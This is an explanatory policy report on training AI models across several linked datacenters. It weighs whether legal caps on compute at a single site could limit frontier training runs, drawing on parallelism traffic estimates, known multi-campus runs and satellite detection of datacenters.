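# Training AI across several datacenters, and whether compute caps on single sites can hold

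## What a per-site cap limits, and how one training run can use several sites

A per-site cap is a proposed legal limit on the AI computing power at one datacenter campus. It counts accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because chips differ in speed, a cap may instead count H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. A site is one campus whose buildings share a location and a local network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 machines, uses a similar boundary and includes only systems on a "contiguous campus". The largest in the survey as of March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips.

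Pilz and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the computation used to train notable AI models to bigger supercomputers. A per-site cap would restrict that source of growth, but it would not limit how many sites a company may own, and optical fiber can connect them. Some proposals therefore add a link cap, a legal maximum on the data rate between two sites. Whether a developer can get around a per-site cap by linking sites depends on what the chips have to send one another during training, and how often.

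### One training step

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them, step by step, until the model predicts text well. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divide a step into four phases:

1. In the forward pass, a portion of text runs through the model's layers and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one).
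2. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed.
3. A chip's memory holds only a small part of the text for one step, so the chip processes several portions in turn and adds up their gradients.
4. In the update, the software moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

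The text that goes into one update is the batch, typically one million to ten million tokens.

Large models need many chips for memory as well as speed. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs four to ten times that, which is more than a single chip can hold.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism, in which copies of the model process different data and combine their updates. Avesani and colleagues give a small example with GPT-2, a 2019 model of about 128 million parameters. Each of eight GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes 65,536 of the batch's 524,288 tokens. Each GPU computes its own gradients, which take up about 256 megabytes. The GPUs then combine their gradients into one set and all apply the same update, so the eight copies stay identical.

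Without that exchange, each copy would learn only from its own share of the text, and the developer would end up with eight different models, each with an eighth of the training. Similarly, four unconnected sites can train four separate models, but they cannot pool their computation in one. If sites had no links, a per-site cap would therefore be a firm limit on the size of a training run.

### What traffic can leave a campus

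Models too large for one chip must be divided in further ways. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers, and data flows from one block to the next. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks called experts. It places the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it. Developers usually combine several of these methods. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Agora*. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s with a four-way combination that included tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with pipeline and expert parallelism but without tensor parallelism.

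The methods differ greatly in how much data they send. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a formula for each. With N parameters and D copies of the model, data parallelism moves 2N(D − 1) numbers per step, regardless of batch size. Pipeline parallelism moves 2bd(P − 1), where b is the number of tokens in the batch, d is the model's width (the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model) and P is the number of pipeline stages. Tensor and expert traffic also grows with b and d, as well as with the number of layers, because chips have to communicate at every layer.

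The table applies the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph to an invented but realistic case: a model with 400 billion parameters, 100 layers and a width of 16,384, a batch of ten million tokens, and two sites that share the work. The row for expert parallelism assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same dimensions.

| Method across the two sites | When the sites must communicate | Numbers moved per step |
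|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Once, when the gradients are ready | 0.8 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | For every portion of the batch, forward and back | 0.3 trillion |
| Expert parallelism | At every layer, for every portion | 16 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | Several times in every layer, for every portion | 66 trillion |

Tensor parallelism is unworkable over long distances because of the delay alone, and the volume of data is a further obstacle. In the GPT-2 example of Avesani and colleagues, chips that share a layer have to combine results every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Light in fiber travels roughly 300 kilometers one way in that time. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a single server or a similarly fast group of chips. This follows the general rule described by Avraham and colleagues of putting the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.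 Connections inside a server carry thousands of gigabits per second, while the network between servers carries hundreds. *FoMoE* (2026), a proposal for training mixture-of-experts models across datacenters, points out that expert parallelism can likewise stay on campus.

The pipeline row shows that pipeline parallelism moves less data than data parallelism in this example. Developers still usually connect sites with data parallelism, because it tolerates late data better. A pipeline stage has nothing to work on until the previous stage sends its output, so delays on the link leave chips idle in the middle of a step. Some idling occurs even on a perfect network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share of a simple pipeline as (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), where P is the number of stages and m is the number of portions into which the developer cuts the batch. With two stages, each stage is idle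 half the time if the batch is a single portion, and a tenth of the time if it is cut into nine. A data-parallel copy of the model can finish its whole share of the batch before it needs anything from the other site. Developers can also postpone the exchange, as in low-communication methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, where copies work alone for many steps between exchanges.

Data parallelism is therefore the easiest method to spread across sites, though some researchers spread pipelines instead. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) places pipeline stages in different cloud regions, on the grounds that exchanging gigabytes of gradients takes too long over slow wide-area links. Avraham and colleagues ran a seven-stage pipeline over volunteers' ordinary internet connections, after compressing the traffic between stages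 about a hundredfold. Their model had 8.6 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Still, anyone drafting a link cap cannot assume that gradients will be the only training traffic between sites.

A typical multi-site run places at least one complete copy of the model at each campus, keeps the fast traffic local, and sends combined gradients over the fiber, so each site only has to be large enough to hold one copy. As a rule of thumb, training takes four to ten times the memory of the model itself. The 400-billion-parameter model above therefore needs three to eight terabytes, or 40 to 100 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cap in the thousands of chips leaves ample room for a copy at each site.

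### When a cap binds

A cap binds when it stops a developer from reaching the training compute it wants. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, and six factors determine it:

**C = sites × chips per site × operations per second × utilization × time × multi-site efficiency**

Operations per second is the rated peak speed of one chip. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a run achieves at a single site. It is lower than compute utilization, the share of time chips spend computing rather than waiting for data, because even a busy chip rarely reaches its rated speed. Multi-site efficiency is the output of the linked sites divided by what the same chips would produce on one campus. It equals 1 for a run at a single site and normally falls below 1 when chips have to wait for data from other sites.

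A per-site cap limits only the second factor, the number of chips at each site. A link cap acts on the last factor by slowing exchanges between sites. A cap on total chips would limit the number of sites multiplied by the number of chips at each.

Take a run of 10^26 operations on H100s. Colossus had a combined speed of 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second according to Pilz and colleagues, which works out at about 10^15 per chip in the 16-bit number format common in training. For utilization, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports 40% to 70% in frontier training, and the low end is the cautious choice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. One chip therefore contributes

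10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

and the run needs about 32,000 chips.

A cap of 50,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents does not constrain this run, because one campus is enough. With a cap of 8,000, the developer needs four sites, and the cap constrains the run only if the developer cannot link four or more sites efficiently. Suppose that linking them reduces their output by a fifth, so that multi-site efficiency is 0.8. The run then takes about 113 days on four sites, or 90 days on five.

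The result depends on the assumptions, and most plausible changes to them weaken the cap. At 70% utilization, the run needs about 18,000 chips, or three capped sites. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the H100's peak at 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can train in that format needs half as many chips as in the base case, or two sites. A single site of 8,000 chips can complete the run in just under a year, so whether the cap binds depends on the developer's deadline as well as the size of the run. Utilization does fall in very large runs, because moving data between chips becomes a bottleneck even inside one datacenter, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the start of that decline at about 10^28 operations for a three-month run on 2024 technology, a hundred times the size of the example.

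Multi-site efficiency is the most uncertain factor. Two equal sites outperform one only if efficiency stays above a half, and four only if it stays above a quarter. Below that, the developer does better to use a single site. *GeoTrain* (2026), which presents software for dividing a training job among locations, reports this result in a simulation of three sites. When the links between sites were slow, both planning programs in the test put the whole job on one site. They began to use several as bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) rose toward 100 gigabits per second, but returned to one when latency (the time a signal takes to travel between two points) reached 100 milliseconds. These thresholds come from a small simulated network and are a poor guide to large campuses, but a link cap has a purpose because a threshold exists. If a regulator can keep efficiency low enough,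 extra sites stop being useful and the per-site cap again limits the training run.

The figure of 10^26 operations is close to current practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a clarification relayed in a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so a cap that keeps a developer from reaching a given capability today may not do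 so two years later.

For most of those Claude models, a cap of 32,000 H100-equivalents per site would have changed nothing, even at the cautious utilization assumed here and with no link to any other campus. But the largest runs, which a cap would be meant to limit, may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN on the forum, thinks that Anthropic's biggest models probably exceeded 10^26 and guesses that a run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If this outsider's estimate is right, the run needs about 480,000 H100s for 90 days under the same assumptions. With a cap of 100,000 per site, the developer would have to use five sites if linking them lost no output, or six if it lost a tenth.

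## Training runs that already span several campuses

A developer who linked five or six campuses to stay under a per-site cap would be extending an existing practice. Google has trained several Gemini models in more than one datacenter, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Nvidia has measured how much output two datacenters lose when they share a job across 1,000 kilometers. Microsoft, Google and a smaller cloud company, WhiteFiber, have also built or advertised larger links. But a network is weaker evidence of training across sites than a finished run, and most of these companies have not disclosed at least one of the distance and the bandwidth.

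### Completed runs at Google and OpenAI

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPUs in multiple datacenters, as it disclosed in its technical report *Gemini* (2023). The chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. Chips within a SuperPod split the model among themselves, and Google used data parallelism between SuperPods. Training was synchronous, meaning every copy of the model waited for the combined gradients before starting the next step. Google found its network's latency and bandwidth sufficient for this, so it did not need low-communication methods such as DiLoCo.

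Gemini 2.5 followed the same pattern with larger groups of chips. In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team at Google (2025) described synchronous data parallelism across multiple pods of 8,960 chips each, so the run used at least 17,920 chips. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. The team attributed the other 6.6% to hardware failures, which interrupted the run several times an hour. About half of the lost time went to regrouping the remaining chips so that training could continue, and half to rare cases when the automatic regrouping failed. The paper does not list waiting for a distant datacenter among the losses, although it may count short waits inside a training step as computing.

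Google gave no distances in either report, and separate datacenters can be buildings on the same campus, which a per-site cap would cover as a whole. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the Gemini 2.5 datacenters as nearby buildings. But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google's largest runs trained fully synchronously on many pods in multiple metropolitan areas. He recalled that the company had done this for Gemini 1.5.

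The layout of Google's sites suggests one way to reconcile the two accounts. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 24 kilometers apart, and a fourth about 80 kilometers away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It reports that Google's software can divide one job among several campuses in such a region. Omaha and Lincoln are separate metropolitan areas, so Dean's description would fit a run over distances of 80 kilometers or less, though it would also fit much longer ones. In either case, some of Google's largest runs have crossed campus boundaries, and a cap on each campus alone would not have prevented those runs.

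The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, transcribes a video in which OpenAI staff discuss training the model. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, says the compute they needed was not available in one cluster and adds, "We had to go to multicluster training". OpenAI also had to change the software it had used for GPT-4. Tootoonchian named no locations, and the clusters could have been on the same campus. GPT-4.5 therefore shows that OpenAI can join separately built clusters in one run, but not that it has done so over long distances.

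### Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers

Nvidia directly compared training at one site with training across two. It first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle datacenter in Chicago. It then split the job between 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away, with a round-trip signal time of 21 milliseconds. The two sites together delivered over 96% of the single-site output, and utilization fell from 51% of the chips' peak speed to 49%. Epoch AI dates the test to May 2025.

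Nvidia's software kept most of the traffic inside each datacenter. The GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, so that each GPU held the site's total for one portion of the parameters. The two sites then combined these totals over the long link, and each site shared the results among its own GPUs. The software also split the long-distance exchange into chunks and sent them during other work, which hid much of the delay.

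Nvidia measured a value of 0.96 for the multi-site efficiency term in the formula for training compute. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example needed 32,000 H100s for 90 days on one campus. The same chips split between two campuses would need 94 days at that efficiency, so a cap of 16,000 H100s per site would delay the developer by only four days.

The test used a tenth as many chips as that example, though. Ten times as many chips working on a batch of the same size would finish each step in about a tenth of the time. The volume of gradients per step would stay the same, so the link would need roughly ten times the bandwidth to keep up. Nvidia did not publish the bandwidth it used, so nobody can work out from the test how low a cap on the link would have to be. Nvidia also sells equipment for this kind of training and has an interest in a good result. Model quality is less of a concern,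 because synchronous data parallelism produces essentially the same update on two sites as on one.

The result helps settle a disagreement about latency. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Dean argued in the Patel interview that a delay of 50 milliseconds matters little, because one step of a large model usually takes a few seconds or more. His Google colleague Noam Shazeer, also interviewed, added that bandwidth is what matters. Nvidia's two sites lost less than 4% of their output at 21 milliseconds, which favors Dean's view, at least for runs with steps of a few seconds or more.

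### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has built a network for training on a much larger scale. It connects AI datacenters built to its Fairwater design, including one campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and another near Atlanta. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers), slightly more than in Nvidia's test. Light in fiber would take about 11 milliseconds to make the round trip on a straight route, and real routes are longer.

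The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft announced the link the following month in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The Wisconsin site was still under construction then. Microsoft finished its first datacenter there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), so a full-size run across both campuses could hardly have happened before that. Microsoft's announcement describes the network's purpose but does not report a completed run.

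Each campus is large by itself. Microsoft's architecture post *Infinite scale* describes a single network that can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs at one site, with 800 gigabits per second between GPUs. Lockwood estimates that a network of this type could connect up to 131,072 GPUs without loss of speed, and identifies the Wisconsin site as a 450-megawatt project that Microsoft had already announced. A link cap would restrict the bandwidth between the two campuses, but Microsoft has given no comparable figure for it.

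Microsoft's dedicated network, which it calls its AI WAN (wide area network), also connects older AI supercomputers and will extend to sites still under construction. Microsoft has published the length of the network's fiber, 120,000 miles, but its two accounts describe that fiber differently. In the announcement, Microsoft says it built some of the cables new and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. It also says it deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, increasing its overall mileage by more than 25% in one year. In the architecture post, Microsoft calls all 120,000 miles "new".

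Microsoft has not published the split between new and repurposed fiber. "New" may mean new to the AI network, in which case the total includes old cables. But fiber that Microsoft already owned would not normally add to its overall mileage, so the 25% increase probably came from new construction or purchases, unless the company counts only fiber in use. The cable routes are probably much shorter than 120,000 miles, because the industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately. On that basis, 120,000 miles would be enough for about 170 strands between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

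Customers for Microsoft's combined sites include OpenAI and Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team. Microsoft lists the work for these sites as pre-training (in which a model first learns from a large body of data), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation. These jobs place very different demands on the link between campuses. The link carries mostly text when one campus generates synthetic data and the other trains on it, but it carries gradients at every step when both pre-train the same model.

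Microsoft evidently intends to do the latter as well. In the announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, describes what amounts to synchronous data parallelism, and Microsoft expects its sites to work together on "nearly real-time model training". Data Center Frontier reports instead that pre-training typically stays at one site and other stages move to a second. Neither of Microsoft's accounts describes this split, and the outlet acknowledges that it wrote parts of the article with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The difference matters for a per-site cap because a developer that can move only the later stages elsewhere would still have to fit pre-training on one capped campus.

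### Links on sale and clusters on offer

WhiteFiber, a cloud company far smaller than Microsoft, began selling a two-site cluster to business customers in October 2026. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the two datacenters are 83 kilometers apart and that WhiteFiber presents them to customers as one cluster. Twelve strands of dark fiber connect the sites. Dark fiber is installed fiber that carries no data until a customer adds transmission equipment.

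The performance figures come from DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, gives a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second in each direction and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, including 0.83 in the fiber itself. DriveNets also says that training benchmarks came close to single-site results, but it does not say how many GPUs took part. Haim stresses reliability more than distance. Training sends data in synchronized bursts, and if the network drops even a tiny fraction of the packets, GPUs stand idle until the missing data arrives.

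The bandwidth of 136 terabits per second is plausible. If six strands carry data in each direction, each carries about 23 terabits per second, and Patel and colleagues put typical deployments at 20 to 60 terabits per second for a pair of strands. The bandwidth is also ample for a model of the size Nvidia tested, since the gradients of 340 billion parameters take up 680 gigabytes at two bytes each, which the link can send in 0.04 seconds. A dozen strands of existing fiber were enough, so a regulator who wanted to prevent such links would have to monitor modest connections as well as networks like Microsoft's.

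Google advertises the largest cluster. Google Cloud offers to connect 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips in one datacenter and more than a million across several sites as a single training cluster, which would take at least eight datacenters of that size. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes nearly linear scaling up to a million chips, meaning that output grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. Google presents this as a product capability and has not specified a training run that used it, the distance between sites or the bandwidth of the links. The paper's figure of 47 petabits per second is the capacity of the network that joins the 134,000 chips, so it doesn't show how much traffic passes between distant sites.

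Nvidia sells network equipment for the same purpose under the name Spectrum-XGS. Its algorithms adjust the network to the distance between datacenters, and the cloud provider CoreWeave was among the first customers, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, a trade-press report on the launch. Smaller developers can therefore buy the technology and don't have to design their own the way Google did.

Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to spread training over multiple campuses, and that OpenAI and Microsoft intended to run giant training runs across the United States. Developers have also kept enlarging single sites. Epoch AI describes plans to expand xAI's Colossus in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts.

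### Why companies split runs without a cap

Companies spread training runs across campuses mainly because of electricity. Microsoft says it built its second Fairwater site so far from the first because the available land and power required spreading the work. Koley and Singh say Google builds near energy sources and connects the campuses because moving electrical power is much harder than moving data over fiber. NVIDIA also cites limits on cooling and space.

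Epoch AI describes how these limits arise in the United States. Training clusters may need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the country's largest power plant. John Ketchum, who heads the utility NextEra, said that some locations could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also reluctant to build expensive transmission lines for one customer whose demand might collapse. They would rather serve several smaller customers, who would be easier to replace.

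Epoch AI estimated that the fiber network for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster, spread over 23 sites next to existing gas plants, would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. It still expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power, because links add points of failure and complicate the software, and a network that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. Tootoonchian's account of GPT-4.5 fits this view that companies split a run only when they have no better option.

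A per-site cap would force developers to split training runs across sites much earlier. Epoch AI's figures imply that one gigawatt can power about 370,000 GPUs of Nvidia's GB200 generation. If its estimate of their speed refers to 8-bit arithmetic, as seems likely, they have the computing power of about a million H100s. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would limit a campus to about 100 megawatts, a quarter or less of the estimated power of Fairwater Wisconsin. A developer would need about ten capped sites to replace a one-gigawatt campus.

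Such a developer would have less trouble getting power from the grid, since small sites avoid the shortage that leads companies to spread training across campuses today, but the number of sites would be a difficulty. Nvidia's published measurement covers two sites, Microsoft's announcement centers on two, and Google has not disclosed how many campuses its largest runs have used. Epoch AI's calculations suggest that synchronous training can work across 23 sites, but that design is still theoretical.

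The table sets out what the companies have disclosed about each project. The Fairwater latency is the minimum that the distance allows.

| Project | Distance | Link bandwidth | Round-trip latency | Scale | What the company has shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Multiple groups of 4,096 TPUs | Completed synchronous run in multiple datacenters |
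| Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 17,920 TPUs | Completed synchronous run in multiple datacenters |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | More than one cluster | Completed run, possibly on a single campus |
| Nvidia test | About 1,000 km | Undisclosed | 21 ms | 3,072 GPUs | Over 96% of single-site output |
| Microsoft Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Undisclosed | At least 11 ms | Design for hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Dedicated network between two campuses |
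| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tbit/s each way | 0.9 ms | Undisclosed | Link on sale, with benchmarks close to single-site results |
| Google TPU 8t | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | More than a million TPUs | Advertised capability |

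## The view that a cap on each site is enough

Google has already trained Gemini models across several campuses, so a per-site cap cannot make large training runs impossible. A supporter of the cap can still argue that it is enough, because a developer who splits a run has to find more land, apply for more permits, hire more staff and maintain more equipment, all at sites that outsiders can watch. If the added expense is high enough, some developers will settle for smaller runs. The others will take longer to prepare, and governments will see the construction long before training starts.

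### How visible a large site is

Governments already regulate datacenters site by site. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 US ballot measures that limited datacenter development and one that favored it. These measures concern local development, not training runs, but a cap on each campus could use the same permits and local officials.

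Large AI sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds them with satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory. Researchers can also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. By December 3, 2026, the group's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

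The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of the capacity of the largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, so regular images can give a regulator many months of warning. Images also let the regulator track construction without relying on the developer's schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company announcements and found inconsistencies.

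Satellite images do not show how many chips a site holds, however. Epoch AI's estimates of the power available to computing equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A campus that appears to be exactly at the cap could therefore be 40% over it, and uncertainty about the type of chip adds to the error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that images alone are unlikely to distinguish AI datacenters from other kinds. A regulator could use satellite images to find large sites, but would need inspectors or company records to measure their computing capacity.

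Large datacenters are much easier to find by satellite than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. One a tenth the size can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.

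This makes it hard to choose the level of the cap. The table uses the forum estimate of a run that needs 480,000 H100s for 90 days and assumes that linking sites loses no output.

| Cap per site (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed | Power per site | Detection by satellite, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | About 100 MW | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 48 | About 10 MW | Near the limit |
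| 1,000 | 480 | About 1 MW | Poor |

A lower cap makes splitting a training run across sites more work, but it also pushes sites toward the size at which satellites can no longer detect them. The 10-megawatt detection limit is uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single analysis, in which an automated classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined developer might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

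### What splitting a run costs

Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. At that rate, a campus at a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion, and five would cost $15 billion. Roughly two thirds of that pays for servers and network equipment, which cost much the same wherever they are. If construction cost a fifth more for five small campuses than for one large one, the whole project would cost only about 6% more.

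In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the fiber linking the sites was a negligible part of the cost, and exchanging data between them added no more than five days to a 100-day run. Using many sites also means more permits and more points of failure, and the developer needs skilled workers and materials at each one. These burdens are harder to price but may matter more.

A cap on each site also limits which training methods developers can use. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but the reverse is not true. If researchers found a better method that required far more communication, developers would need one large campus to use it, and the cap would prevent them from building one. This is an advantage for a government that wants to slow progress, though nobody knows whether such a method will appear.

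Companies seem to value large datacenters. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cap would take away something developers are paying a lot for. It is less clear how much a cap would slow their training runs, because a large campus has other uses and may be easier to manage.

### Sevilla's forecast for training over the internet

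A per-site cap would be pointless if thousands of small participants could together train a frontier model, since each would be far below the cap. Jaime Sevilla concludes in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that such training is technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade.

The computation used in such projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. But the projects started from almost nothing, and by the end of 2025 their largest models had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, the projects would catch up after five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

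Slow connections are the main technical obstacle. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years. Developers reduce the delay by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, participants' machines alternated between working alone for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for seven. Sevilla calculates that stronger compression could allow a run with 64 times as much computation, and that exchanging data while the machines do other work could allow a further fourfold increase.

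Those two gains would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 operations to about 1.5 × 10^25, a thirtieth of the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. Reaching frontier scale would therefore require further techniques, and Sevilla acknowledges that developers have not tested many of them at scale or in combination. The claim that frontier scale is feasible is a reasonable judgment about the direction of research, but no one has demonstrated it.

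Sevilla's doubts are mostly about who would supply the chips. The largest active network in the article, Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, some 300 times less than a frontier datacenter. Two older projects suggest how far such networks might grow:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to GPT-4's generation of models.
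- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI site, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

Sevilla estimates from these cases that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The range is wide because the two projects differ so much. Bitcoin pays its participants, so a training network would probably need a comparable reward to approach the upper end. Frontier companies are unlikely to supply this growth, since they can afford datacenters that train more efficiently.

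Two runs from 2026 fit the cautious side of the forecast. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Avraham and colleagues' open volunteer run lasted 40 days in May and June and used 3.1 × 10^22 operations. Twentyfold growth from the largest earlier runs would mean about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, and both runs were far below that. However, two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Covenant's was already in progress when Sevilla wrote.

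### An earlier judgment, from 2025

Transformer's early 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* was more doubtful about the technology. In it, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed mainly to delay and bandwidth. Every connection along a route adds a fixed delay as equipment loads and unloads data, and long routes have more connections. Light also travels through fiber at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Training large models requires sending huge amounts of data through cables of limited bandwidth. Erdil thought the problem would get worse as models grew, and that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

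Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers has since weakened the point about latency for companies with their own fiber. Epoch AI's 23-site design allows 28 microseconds for the equipment at each connection, or less than a millisecond across all the sites. Bandwidth remains a serious constraint, but a company can buy more of it.

Erdil's judgment about ordinary computers has held up better. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant's run had about 20 participants at a time, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are expensive datacenter chips. The resulting model resembled a good one from 2023 or 2024.

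The article's policy argument came from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power. They pointed out that only around a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity for frontier training, even counting all their sites together. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Heim and Pilz also expected sites to be hard to keep secret, because the buildings would be large and laying the fiber would require conspicuous construction.

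Transformer also warned about reinforcement learning, which requires fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training. By the end of 2025, Prime Intellect had used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, according to Sevilla. Most of them generated attempts at problems, often with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group updated the model. The first group did four times as much computation as the second. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's development, slow links between sites do less to stop developers from getting around a per-site cap by splitting the work.

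### The same arguments applied to one company's campuses

Much of this evidence is about communities that train over the internet, which a cap on each site would not affect. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents affects only organizations that would otherwise spend more than $3 billion on a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these communities from large cloud companies that train across their own clusters, and Sevilla makes the same distinction.

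Most of the technical reasons for doubt do not apply to such a company. It can install dedicated fiber, so the speed of home connections does not matter. It already has the chips or the money to buy them, so Sevilla's main reason for expecting internet projects to stay behind does not apply. It can also put identical, reliable machines at every site and does not have to trust strangers. It still has to pay the extra cost, but such developers are the best able to do so.

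The delay is longer for a company with only one large campus, because it may need up to two years to build the others. Google and Microsoft already have several. A company might also rent capacity from a cloud provider, but the provider would then know about it.

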